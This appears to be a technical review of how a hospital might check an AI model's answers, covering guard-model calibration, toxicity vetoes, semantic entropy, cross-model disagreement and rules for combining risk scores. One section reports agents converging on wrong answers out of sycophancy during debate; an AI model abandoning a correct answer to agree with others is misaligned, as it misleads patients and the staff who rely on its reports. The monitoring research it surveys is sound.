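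Yadav summarizes loss over all levels of coverage in one score, where lower is better. Sending comments to a person in order of u scored 0.504, while using the spread scored 0.542, barely better than a random order (0.546). The advantage of u was largely a coincidence, because the model overstated toxicity so much that when it reported 0.5, only about 24% of raters objected, close to the 17% at which a person helps most. After Yadav recalibrated the probabilities, ranking by u scored 0.554, worse than random. Ranking by the expected loss of the better automatic action, min(5p, 1 − p), scored 0.505 without relying on that coincidence, so an operator with calibrated probabilities should use it.

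The spread's AUROC for finding disagreement fell to 0.52 on 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset. For Perspective and the other specialist classifier tested this way, the spread also did worse than the model's own confidence. The case for keeping disagreement and decision cost separate is therefore stronger than the case for using the spread to find disagreement.

### How well calibrated guard models are

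Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. When the guards judged models' answers, their average ECEs ranged from 0.11 to 0.28. The ECE here compares a guard's accuracy with its confidence in whichever verdict it gave. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Calibration also depended on which model had generated the answer. On prompts designed to trick models into harmful replies, one guard, WildGuard, had an ECE of 0.09 on answers from Qwen and 0.37 on answers from Koala, so if the hospital replaces the model behind its assistant, it should check the guard's calibration again.

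More recent figures are somewhat better. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found an average ECE of about 0.13 for four guards, compared with 0.205 for six general-purpose models asked to moderate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average of 0.0875 for its own guard, the lowest in its comparison. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), extra training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but it was still between 0.23 and 0.29 on one benchmark.

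An average also may not show where the errors fall. One of Hu's general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless content with high confidence. On average, the guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, Google's guard, missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the items it missed fall outside that policy.

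The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T fitted on labelled examples. With T = 3, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.73. Hu fitted T for each general-purpose model on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half, where ECE fell to between a third and a sixth of its original value. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The guards' average ECE on answers fell by at most 0.033, and the best-calibrated guard's ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145. The two studies rescaled different models, but the contrast suggests that the labelled examples need to resemble the text the guard will classify.

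Rescaling can't help much when nearly all the scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless content, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches).

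### Languages and dialects

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, gave an open toxicity classifier harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as ones that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Its typical score on them was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, which is missing from its listed training data. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of the implicitly hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese. Adjusting the threshold for each language would even out these rates, but the classifier would still be weak, because its AUROC on these deliberately difficult sentences was between 0.52 and 0.64 in all eleven languages.

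A model's confidence doesn't drop enough on inputs it handles poorly. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible decision, using the same items in 14 languages. Accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil. Toxicity was among the worst tasks, with accuracy on human-translated items 37 points lower in Swahili than in English.

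Du and colleagues used 500 labelled items per language to set new thresholds, which brought accuracy back to 94.9% but lowered coverage to 85% in English and only 60% in Tamil. The models did better on items translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items in all 23 comparisons, so a hospital that tested the check on machine-translated questions would overestimate how well it works.

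Unbalanced training data can cause a guard to flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a guard whose developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-certainty. The developers fixed this by balancing harmful and harmless examples within each language.

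Dialects of English raise a similar problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than posts in Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter on prompts for image generators flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English at a rate 28 points higher than those in Standard American English. A control with as many typing errors indicated that unfamiliar spelling alone wasn't the cause. Indian English showed almost no gap. Even if the hospital's assistant always replies in standard English, a guard that also reads the patient's message could penalise her dialect.

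Some of this bias comes from the labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. A classifier perfectly calibrated to raters who lack that information can still be unfair to people who speak the dialect.

### Medical text that looks harmful

Hospital leaflets have to discuss bleeding, overdoses, sex and self-harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) analysed a guard's mistakes and found that the main cause of false alarms was trigger words in harmless contexts. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that a safety model classed "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

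A toxicity score depends as much on the policy behind it as on the words. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three guards on the same therapy dialogues. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2%, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard 3's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. The hospital's assistant is mainly meant to give medical advice, so the hospital would have to switch that category off or ignore it. OpenAI's category definitions, as given in *aiXamine* (2025), exclude sex education and sexual health from "sexual" content. But the self-harm category includes any content that portrays self-injury, which could cover a leaflet that teaches parents to recognise it.

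A false alarm on these subjects can do harm, because a patient who writes about self-harm and gets a blank refusal may not ask again. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, argue that a generic refusal is not enough when someone needs safe medical advice or a referral. If the toxicity check holds back an answer about self-harm, the hospital should at least show a crisis number and alert a nurse.

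### A term or a veto?

An operator can include the toxicity score as one term in the combined score, or use it as a veto that can hold an output by itself.

If toxicity is a term in the combined score, the operator has only one threshold to test and explain. Weak signs can also add up. An answer may be slightly condescending, loosely supported by the leaflet and different from two of the five other runs. None of these alone would justify holding it, but together they might. Combining the scores also limits the damage from false alarms. If a guard gives 0.6 to a correct explanation of a chlamydia test, strong support from the leaflet can keep the combined score low enough for the patient to see it.

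Strong support can cancel a true alarm in the same way. If the answer that calls the patient stupid scores 0.95 for toxicity and 0 on the other three checks, its plain average is 0.24, and the system releases it at a threshold of 0.33. The leaflet's support is evidence that the medical claims are right, but it has no bearing on whether the hospital may insult a patient. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) write in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that one toxic element is enough to cause harm, whereas a text is safe only if all the reasons for calling it safe hold. A veto follows that logic. It also records why the answer was held, so the system can rewrite the tone instead of searching for more documents, and it lets the operator set a separate threshold for each language.

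With a veto, every false alarm holds back an output. Under Llama Guard 3's default policy, a veto might hold back more than a quarter of routine advice if the hospital's answers resemble the therapy dialogues. It would be better to change the policy than to let support from the leaflet outweigh the guard's score, because that would also release the insult. A veto on abuse therefore seems the better choice for a hospital, provided that staff set its threshold using their own labelled answers, including plenty about sex, self-harm and medication. Scores below the threshold can still enter the combined score, so that weak signs add up, although a guard that puts nearly every score at 0 or 1 would produce few weak signs.

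## What does disagreement between models or agents reveal?

The retrieval, entailment and toxicity checks can work from a single answer, but the disagreement check needs several. For the blood thinner question, one of the five extra answers differed from the rest, which gave a risk score of 0.20. Counting the answers that differ is the simplest way to score disagreement. An operator can also measure how the answers split into groups, or ask different models instead of asking the same one again.

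### Sampling one model

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can generate a different answer every time, though often only the wording changes. "Stop the tablets two days before" and "take no tablets in the last 48 hours" share few words but give the same advice, so comparing the exact text would overstate the model's uncertainty.

Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and test each pair for entailment in both directions, using an NLI model or another language model. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If a fraction p_k of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

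H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

which is 0 when all the answers are in one group and highest when each answer has its own.

The five answers about the blood thinner form a group of four and a group of one, so H = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by its highest possible value, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 for five answers, to get a risk score between 0 and 1. The score here is 0.31. Using 0.31 in place of 0.20 would raise the plain average of the four checks from 0.23 to 0.26.

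| How the five answers divide | Share outside the largest group | Semantic entropy (bits) | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| All five differ | 0.80 | 2.32 | 1 |

Semantic entropy is higher when two dissenters disagree with each other than when they agree, while a count of dissenters is the same in both cases. *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets out a version that weights each answer by its likelihood, which requires access to the model's word probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers without weighting them works about as well, so semantic entropy can be used even with models that return only text.

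Across 30 combinations of question sets and models, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. The models date from 2023, and most answers were about a sentence long. Generating ten extra answers per question also takes a lot of computing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the computing needed by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

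The grouping step can make mistakes. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the answers went into separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer. The hospital's answers "stop two days before" and "stop two days before and restart the next morning" would also go into separate groups.

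Long answers take more work to compare, because two paragraphs may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. An answer with four claims could require dozens of calls to a model before the patient sees it.

### The same wrong answer every time

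Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They warn that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training.

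If every answer falls into one group, that group's share in the formula is 1 and the entropy is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, and taking more samples only makes that measurement more precise. If the assistant has a 95% chance of answering "two days before" each time, five samples will all give that wrong advice 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

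The way developers train models can make this more common. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then align it by training it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) gave 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed around common misconceptions, to the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Each version answered every question ten times. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned model. The average number of groups per question was 9.3 for the base model and 3.6 for the aligned model.

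The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Liu grouped answers by their overlap in pairs of letters. When Liu regrouped the aligned model's answers by entailment, using three NLI models, only 6% to 9% of the questions had a single group. The NLI models may have been too strict, since they often separated answers that differed only in supporting detail. Raising the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200 also reduced the share of questions with a single group, from 32% to 8% on a set of 50 questions. For other aligned models, the share was between 0.5% and 5.5%, so an operator can't assume that one model's figure applies to another.

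When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is always 0. Right and wrong answers to such questions therefore get the same score, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This affected 40% of the 790 questions in the full TruthfulQA set. On those questions, the model's average uncertainty about each next word had an AUROC of 0.60, which is better than chance but too weak to decide much by itself.

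Repetition doesn't fully explain the poor results, because semantic entropy reached only 0.57 even on the questions where the answers varied. TruthfulQA is a hard test for any method based on a model's own uncertainty, since its questions tend to elicit confident mistakes. The base model wouldn't necessarily be easier to check. Its ten answers per question fell into nearly ten groups on average, so its score would be close to the maximum for almost every question, which is hardly more useful than a score stuck at 0.

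An operator can measure the problem without labelled data before relying on a sampling check. Liu suggests sampling ten answers per question and counting how often all ten fall into one group. If that happens on more than 5% of questions, Liu considers the check unreliable for that model and task. The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb, and a high rate may be harmless if the model is nearly always right. The hospital could read a sample of the unanimous answers to see how many are wrong.

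### Asking different models

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Once several models or agents answer the same question, there are two kinds of variation to measure: each agent may be unsure of its own answer, and the agents may differ from one another. (An agent is a model with its own instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine.)

The standard way to separate the two starts from the probabilities p_i that each of N agents gives to the possible answers, and their average p̄. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

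H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(p_i) + I.

The sum is the average entropy of the individual agents. I is the mutual information between the answer and the agent, which measures how much knowing the agent helps predict the answer. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, follow the usual terminology and call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

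Suppose three agents are deciding whether to tell the patient to stop her tablets or keep taking them. The table gives each agent's probability for "stop" and the entropies in bits.

| Panel | Probabilities of "stop" | Total entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Confident but split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
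| Confident and agreed | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The unsure panel and the split panel have the same average probability, 0.65, so they have the same total entropy. In the unsure panel, every agent is uncertain, perhaps because the question is unclear. In the split panel, no agent is very uncertain, but at least one must be wrong. The panel that agrees has low entropy on both measures, so these measures give little warning if all three agents have made the same mistake.

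If each agent gives one vote without a probability, its individual entropy is 0, and the formula counts all the variation as mutual information. The decomposition therefore needs either probabilities or several samples from each agent. Even then, the two estimates reveal less than their names suggest. Wawer and Chudziak cite findings that they are strongly correlated in practice, and note that mutual information can't show why the agents differ.

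Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the same idea to free text, with similarity in place of entropy. They call the parts AU (aleatoric), EU (epistemic) and TU (total):

- AU = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers
- TU = 1 − the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the other models
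- EU = TU − AU

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers "two days before" in every sample, so AU is 0. Two other models give answers whose average similarities to the assistant's are 0.9 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, so TU is 1 − 0.7 = 0.30, and EU is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. Repeatedly sampling the assistant alone would not have revealed this disagreement. Since AU and EU add up to TU, an operator who wants one number can skip the decomposition and measure how far the assistant's answers are from the other models' answers.

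Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks. For a fair comparison, they computed AU from ten samples of one model and TU from two samples of each of the five. TU had the higher average AUROC on every task. The gains were largest on HotpotQA (0.15), on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation (0.14), and on translation from German (0.13). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

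EU also helped detect errors that sampling misses. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the model was most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones. This is good evidence that comparing a model's answers with those of other models can reveal some confident mistakes.

The effect on released answers was smaller than one might expect from the AUROC figures. With coverage fixed at 80%, replacing AU with TU raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 69.2% but lowered it on TruthfulQA from 75.0% to 73.0%. Cross-model disagreement was least useful for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising a news article, because two good summaries can differ greatly. In the hospital, it would suit questions about doses and fasting times better than requests to explain a diagnosis in plain words. Testing for entailment may also be safer than comparing embeddings,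 which may place "stop the tablets" close to "keep taking the tablets".

The other model doesn't have to generate an answer at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer. They record the probability p_t that the verifier assigned to each of the answer's T tokens, and compute the perplexity

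exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t),

which is 1 if the verifier was certain of every token and rises with its surprise. Suppose the answer has four tokens, to which the verifier gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.9. The perplexity is 2.36. If the second token had also had a probability of 0.9, it would have been 1.14.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, while the first model's own entropy had 0.59. The verifier didn't have to be the more capable model. Results were more mixed on TriviaQA, where a Qwen model's surprise at a small Llama model's answers had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the Llama model's own entropy. According to Gorbett and Jana, having the verifier generate its own answer for comparison works better but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

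Perplexity is an average over tokens, so, like the mean entailment score, it can hide a single bad value. If an answer has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.05, its perplexity is 1.14, only slightly above the 1.11 it would be without the surprising token. If that token is the number of days, the check will probably miss it. A hospital would have to apply the score to one claim at a time.

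### Votes, reasons and repeated runs

A vote count gives the same confidence to every three-to-two split among five agents, however good or bad the minority's reasons are. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) tested whether the reasons help predict whether the majority is right. Five agents answered 2,750 yes/no and multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. All five ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, but had different roles, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier, and none saw the others' answers.

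When the vote was split, the model read all five explanations and scored the disagreement on several features, including how much the two sides used the same evidence, how strong the minority's argument was and how certain the majority sounded. A logistic regression fitted on labelled questions used these scores and the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
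|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| One model call that reads all five answers | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| DiscoUQ (vote share and scored reasons) | 0.802 | 0.036 |

DiscoUQ's improvement in ranking over the best baseline is small and inconsistent. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, plain vote counting had an AUROC of 0.796 and DiscoUQ had 0.766. When the vote was most divided, the single model call did better than DiscoUQ. The comparison with that call is imperfect because it chose its own answer, which sometimes differed from the majority's.

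The difference in ECE is larger, but it is less impressive than it looks because Jiang fitted DiscoUQ to labelled answers but not the baselines. Rescaling the baselines' scores might have closed much of the gap, as it did for the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch tested. The gain in coverage is better evidence that the reasons are useful. On the MMLU questions, 66% of the answers could be released at 95% accuracy using DiscoUQ, compared with 40% using vote counting.

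Jiang also replaced some of the Qwen agents with a Llama model on two benchmarks. The mixed teams disagreed less often, but their votes were more informative. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of the vote count rose from 0.798 to 0.881, which was higher than the 0.867 obtained by analysing the Qwen team's reasons. For an operator who runs five copies of one model, adding a different model may be a better first step than analysing the copies' reasons.

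Agents that use tools can also vary in what they do before they answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each agent could search for documents, open one or give its final answer, and Mehta counted the different sequences of actions across the ten runs of each question.

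When an agent used at most two sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both variation and errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. The AUROC for detecting failures ranged from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini. These AUROC figures use the best of several measures for each model, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

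Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. It was more effective to release an answer only when all three runs agreed:

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

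For the first three models, selective risk was therefore about 12% to 13%, even though the system withheld around 40% of the answers or more. Gemini hardly improved. Checking for agreement can't catch errors that an agent repeats, and the agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These repeated errors made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so disagreement could reveal a smaller share of the more consistent model's mistakes. The true error rates may be a little lower, because Mehta marked answers by matching text. Among the hard questions that an agent had answered consistently and apparently wrongly, about 30% of the answers were correct but worded differently from the reference.

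### Recording answers before agents discuss them

Many systems let agents read one another's answers and revise their own. This can improve the final answer, but it also changes what disagreement measures. Suppose two of three agents tell the patient to stop her tablets two days before the procedure, and the third tells her to ring the endoscopy unit, as the leaflet advises. If the system scores disagreement before the agents share their answers, the risk score is 0.33, the fraction of agents that dissent. If the third agent then reads the other two answers and switches to theirs, the score falls to 0, although no agent has looked at any new evidence.

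Wawer and Chudziak cite several studies in which this happens. Estornell and Liu (2024) found that agents with common training data converge on shared misconceptions when they debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that agents may agree with one another out of sycophancy, and that longer exchanges make this worse. In experiments by Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), groups of models reached premature consensus within two rounds.

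The system should therefore save each agent's answer and reasons before any agent sees another's. These first answers are the most independent ones available, although agents that run on the same model are never fully independent. The system can still release the answer the agents reach after discussion. A dissenting agent may persuade the others by finding the relevant line in the leaflet, in which case the first vote would overstate the risk. If the system saves both votes, staff can use labelled answers to test which vote better predicts errors. They can also look for cases where a correct minority switched to the majority's wrong answer, which they couldn't find from the final vote alone.

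### What the agents disagree about

Agents can have a high disagreement score without lacking knowledge. Wawer and Chudziak studied the moderation of online comments, where people often disagree about the right decision. Five agents, all running on GPT-5.4-Nano, decided whether to keep or remove each comment. Their instructions gave them different priorities: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. The study used 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech collection, which includes each human rater's scores. It tested how well the agents' disagreement identified the quarter of comments on which the raters disagreed most.

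The entropy of the five votes had an AUROC of 0.66. A second signal also took into account whether the agents had written similar justifications, and reached 0.72. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement did about as well, at 0.73. The second signal sorts comments into four classes, where "agreed" means that at least four of the five agents made the same decision:

| Agents' justifications | Agents' decisions | Number of comments | Average human disagreement (0–1) |
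|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agreed | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agreed | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

Human raters disagreed most about comments where the agents raised similar points but reached opposite decisions. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that such cases may involve a conflict of values and are good candidates for human review. They also propose automating the decision when agents agree for similar reasons, but their results give little support for this. People disagreed more about those comments than about ones where the agents agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so the comparison is uncertain, but automating release on this basis would still be risky.

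A rule that sent every split decision to a person would have sent 762 of the 1,000 comments. Much of the disagreement came from the agents' instructions. When all five had the same instructions, the extra signal from their justifications disappeared. An operator who gives agents opposing priorities will get disagreement on many outputs, and has to decide whether its staff and users actually hold those priorities.

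One comment in the study was a complaint that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying "everything we built". The agents concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it. They may have disagreed over whether to protect a group or political speech. Or they may have lacked context, since the comment doesn't identify "these people" and the rest of the conversation might have resolved the disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't determine which explanation is right. The agents' justifications may not help either, since a model can generate a plausible reason after it has made a decision.

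If the hospital's agents disagree because a question is unclear or a fact is missing, the system can ask the patient or search again. But if they disagree about whether to give survival figures to a patient who has asked only about side effects, searching again or adding a sixth agent won't resolve it, because the hospital first has to decide on a policy.

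## How are the separate scores turned into one number?

After running the four checks, the system has four risk scores and must decide whether to release the answer. For example, the hospital's assistant might produce two answers, A and B, unrelated to the lettered outputs in the earlier table. Answer A gives a patient the right fasting times but mocks her for asking. Answer B, about when to restart a medicine after an operation, is polite, but the leaflet only partly supports it and some of the extra answers differ from it.

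| | Retrieval | Entailment | Toxicity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Both rows average 0.25, so a hospital that averaged the scores and set its release threshold at 0.30 would release both answers. Other rules give the two answers different scores, but they don't always agree on which answer scores higher.

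### Weighted averages

The weighted average is

R = Σ w_k r_k, with Σ w_k = 1,

where r_k is the risk score from check k and w_k is its weight. The rule assumes that a low score on one check can make up for a high score on another. That is how answer A gets through: its good scores for retrieval, entailment and disagreement buy off the insult. A check can hold an output by itself only if its weight is larger than the release threshold.

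The hospital could raise the weight of toxicity to 0.40 and give the other checks 0.20 each. Answer A would then score 0.34, and the system would hold it. But answer B's score would fall to 0.20, because its politeness would count for more.

Operators often choose the weights by hand, which takes no labelled data. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a filter for the shared memory of a group of agents, combines eight components with fixed weights. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) screens users' prompts with a weighted sum of a classifier's confidence, the prompt's similarity to known attacks and an entailment probability. It also sends a prompt to a person if the three scores disagree or their sum is close to the threshold. A similar rule would help with answer A, which has one score of 0.70 and three of 0.15 or less.

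With labels, an operator can tune the weights instead. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package of the same name that averages several confidence scores using default, user-chosen or tuned weights. To tune them, the user supplies questions with ideal answers. The package grades the model's answers as correct or incorrect and searches for the weights that give, for example, the highest AUROC. If a hospital tuned its four weights on grades like these, answer A would count as correct, so the grades would provide no reason to give toxicity any weight.

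The exact form of the sum may matter less than its inputs. *NExT-Guard* (2026) adds up signals from inside a model as it generates text, weights each by how well it separates safe from unsafe text, and stops the model if the sum gets too high. Replacing the sum with a random forest, a more flexible learned rule, gave similar results. However, those signals all concern safety, and the choice of rule probably matters more when the scores measure different faults, as the hospital's do.

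### The maximum and separate vetoes

The maximum,

R = max_k r_k,

gives answer A 0.70 and answer B 0.35. With a threshold of 0.30 the system holds both, and with 0.50 it holds only A. No good score can offset a bad one. The rule needs no labels to compute, but it assumes that 0.35 is equally worrying on every check.

With separate vetoes, the scores don't have to share a scale. Each check k has its own threshold t_k, and the system holds the output if r_k > t_k for any check. An operator needs labels for each kind of fault to set these thresholds well. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses such a rule to decide when an automated business process should stop for a person. The process stops if the current situation has occurred too few times before, if the next step is too uncertain, or if too much money is at stake. These conditions are measured by a count, an entropy and a sum of money, so averaging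 them would mean little.

Neither rule treats several moderate risk scores as worse than one. Answer B has three, but its maximum would still be 0.35 if two of them were 0. False alarms from separate vetoes do accumulate, so if each of four vetoes wrongly held 3% of good outputs, together they could hold up to 12%.

Different failures can also lead to different actions. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks the scores by priority, and the first one above its threshold determines what the system does. In the paper's example, a high unsafety score leads to a refusal, while a high uncertainty score only adds a warning to the answer. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) gives each check one of three modes, so that a failure blocks the output, sends it to a person, or is only recorded. This gate was built to compare versions of a system, but it decides on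 each test answer first, so the hospital could use the same rule on live answers.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a commercial cloud service that also keeps the scores separate. It scores a response for grounding (whether the source supports it) and for relevance to the question. The operator sets a minimum for each score, and the service blocks any response that falls below either minimum. If both minimums are 0.7, a response with a grounding score of 1.0 and a relevance score of 0.45 is blocked, even though the two scores average 0.725.

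Harm checks also have separate settings. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four levels of confidence, from none to high, for each category of harmful content. If the filter had medium confidence that answer A was an insult, the medium setting would block it but the low setting would not. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a blocking threshold for each category, based on the harm's probability, severity, or both.

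Even with a separate threshold for each check, a check's own score can be an average. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that returns a support score, which is roughly the share of claims that are supported. In one of its examples, an answer that correctly names the director of *Titanic* but wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast scores 0.54. Like the mean entailment score, this score can hide an unsupported claim among supported ones, so the service's optional score for each claim would be safer for medical advice.

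### Noisy-or

The noisy-or rule lets weak signs add up while giving a single high score a large effect:

R = 1 − Π (1 − r_k).

The method treats each risk score as the probability that one kind of fault spoils the answer. The answer is good only if every fault is absent. If the faults are independent, the probability of a good answer is the product of the probabilities that each fault is absent, and the combined risk R is one minus that product. For answer A, R = 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.78. For answer B, R = 1 − 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.98 × 0.67 = 0.70.

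The formula has no weights to fit, but it only makes sense if the scores are real probabilities, and converting a similarity score into a probability requires labelled outputs. It also turns several small risks into a high combined score. Four scores of 0.10 give 0.34, so at a threshold of 0.30 the system would hold an answer rated low-risk on every check. The operator needs a higher threshold than they would when averaging the scores, and has to raise it again after adding a check.

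When two checks detect the same fault, the combined score counts it twice. For example, answer B's retrieval and entailment scores may both be poor because the search found the wrong leaflet. Without the retrieval score, noisy-or would give answer B 0.57 instead of 0.70.

*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses the same rule in terms of confidence. A judging model compares a chatbot's answer with a reference answer in several steps and gives a confidence score for each. The method multiplies these scores and sends the case to a person if the product is too low. Three steps at 0.90 give 0.73, so a longer chain of reasoning looks less reliable even when the model is equally confident at every step.

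### Likelihood ratios

The rules so far use the scores as they come. With labelled outputs, the hospital can measure how strongly each score indicates a bad output. The likelihood ratio of a score is

L_k = P(r_k | bad) / P(r_k | good),

the share of bad outputs that get such a score, divided by the share of good outputs that do. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the output is bad, and one below 1 is evidence that it is good. If the checks are independent among bad outputs and also among good ones, the ratios multiply. The combined score is then the sum of their logarithms, Σ log L_k.

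Suppose staff label 10,000 outputs, find that 10% are bad, and count how many have scores close to those of the two answers. (These figures are invented.)

| Check | Near A's score: bad, good | Ratio | Near B's score: bad, good | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30%, 40% | 0.75 | 24%, 20% | 1.2 |
| Entailment | 20%, 50% | 0.4 | 30%, 10% | 3 |
| Toxicity | 6%, 0.2% | 30 | 81%, 90% | 0.9 |
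| Disagreement | 30%, 60% | 0.5 | 30%, 12% | 2.5 |
| Product | | 4.5 | | 8.1 |

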